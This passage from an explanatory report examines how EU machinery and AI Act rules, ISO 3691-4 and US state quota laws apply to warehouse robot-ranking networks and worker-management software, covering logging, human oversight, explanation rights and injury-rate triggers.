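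| EU AI Act, worker management | If the policy assigns work by individual behaviour, or monitors workers | Tests, logs, human oversight and some explanations | 2 December 2027 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Hardly | Tests of the vehicles' safety functions | Voluntary |
| US state quota laws | No, only the resulting quota | Written quotas and work-speed records | 2022 onwards, depending on the state |

### Machines and safety components in the EU

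The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces an older directive on machinery and covers the robots themselves. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks and show that it meets a list of safety requirements. For machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement. It must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data are kept for a year.

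One requirement comes close to requiring an explanation. Where relevant, such machines must communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". A display that tells a picker that a robot has stopped because someone is in its way would probably meet this requirement. The clause probably does not cover the reasons for robot 12's place in a priority order, since it concerns how a machine deals with the people around it.

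The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component of certain products, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this part of the Act in July 2026. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, no longer counts as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does.

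A network that only ranks robots for a checked planner seems to fall outside the definition, because its purpose is throughput and its worst ranking would delay robots without making them collide. A network that sent moves straight to the robots would be a harder case, and the answer might depend on whether the brakes and sensors could prevent an injury on their own. Under the law, a company therefore has less to prove about a network if it puts good safeguards around it.

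The July changes also moved machinery into a different part of the Act, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, and lists the rules the Commission must carry over, including those on logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The reporting rules could eventually produce a better public record than the one for Erith.

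The Act defines human oversight as people's ability to understand a system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It doesn't require a complete account of each decision. An engineer with good test results, a replay tool and a working fallback could reasonably argue that the system meets most of this definition, though it would be harder to show that people can interpret a ranking of 100 robots.

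### Software that manages workers

The AI Act separately treats some workplace software as high-risk, including AI that allocates tasks based on people's individual behaviour or traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the July changes postponed them to 2 December 2027.

A dispatch policy would probably come under the Act if it learned which pickers were fastest and sent them more pods, but probably not if it treated every station alike, even if it doubled the pace. Software that ranks pickers by their hourly rate would more clearly be covered. Because one extra input can bring a fleet policy under the Act, an overseer should find out whether the network receives data on individual workers. Neither the priority network nor GRAND receives such data.

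An employer using such a system will have to tell workers and their representatives beforehand, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If one of the system's decisions seriously affects a worker, the worker can ask for an explanation of the system's role. This is the strongest right to an explanation in any of these laws, but it covers decisions about a person, such as a warning for slow work, not decisions about which robot gives way.

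Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley, a law firm, notes that companies can also sell further copies of an existing model after the deadline if the design stays materially the same. It isn't clear whether retraining a network on new data would count as a significant change.

### Driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023 as a second edition, is an international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, a category that includes many warehouse robots. The standard is voluntary, but buyers and inspectors often rely on it. It covers matters such as braking, speed, emergency stops, detecting people and marking the areas where trucks operate, and it sets out how to verify them.

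The standard covers control systems that are separate from the truck, so it may cover fleet-management software. But a robot that brakes correctly for a person passes the relevant test whether it was driving towards its goal or away from it. An assessor applying the standard has no reason to ask how the software ranked the robots, and a jam that hurts nobody would not breach it.

### Quotas in the United States

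No federal rule in the United States limits warehouse quotas. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can act against serious hazards, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Worker Safety and Health* found that OSHA rarely identifies and addresses ergonomic hazards in warehouses. Senate staff put the maximum penalty at just over $16,000 for each serious violation in 2024. Cases can also fail, as when a Washington state judge dismissed a regulator's allegations of serious ergonomic violations at Amazon, a ruling the company pointed out in The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*.

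California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to give workers a written description of each quota. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal, rest or toilet breaks, or from following safety law. A worker who believes a quota did so can request 90 days of their own work-speed data. New York, Washington and Minnesota have since passed similar laws.

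State quota laws apply when workers can be disciplined for missing a required speed. If robots deliver pods faster and nobody faces discipline, there may be no quota to disclose. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas, but California fined it nearly $6 million over quotas in June 2024. No state quota law requires the company to explain why the fleet delivers work at a particular rate.

Minnesota's law comes closest to oversight by results. It requires the state to open an investigation when a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. With the 2023 national average of 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, the threshold would be 6.24, slightly below Amazon's overall rate that year. An investigator could begin without understanding the fleet's software, but only after a year with more than six injuries per 100 workers.
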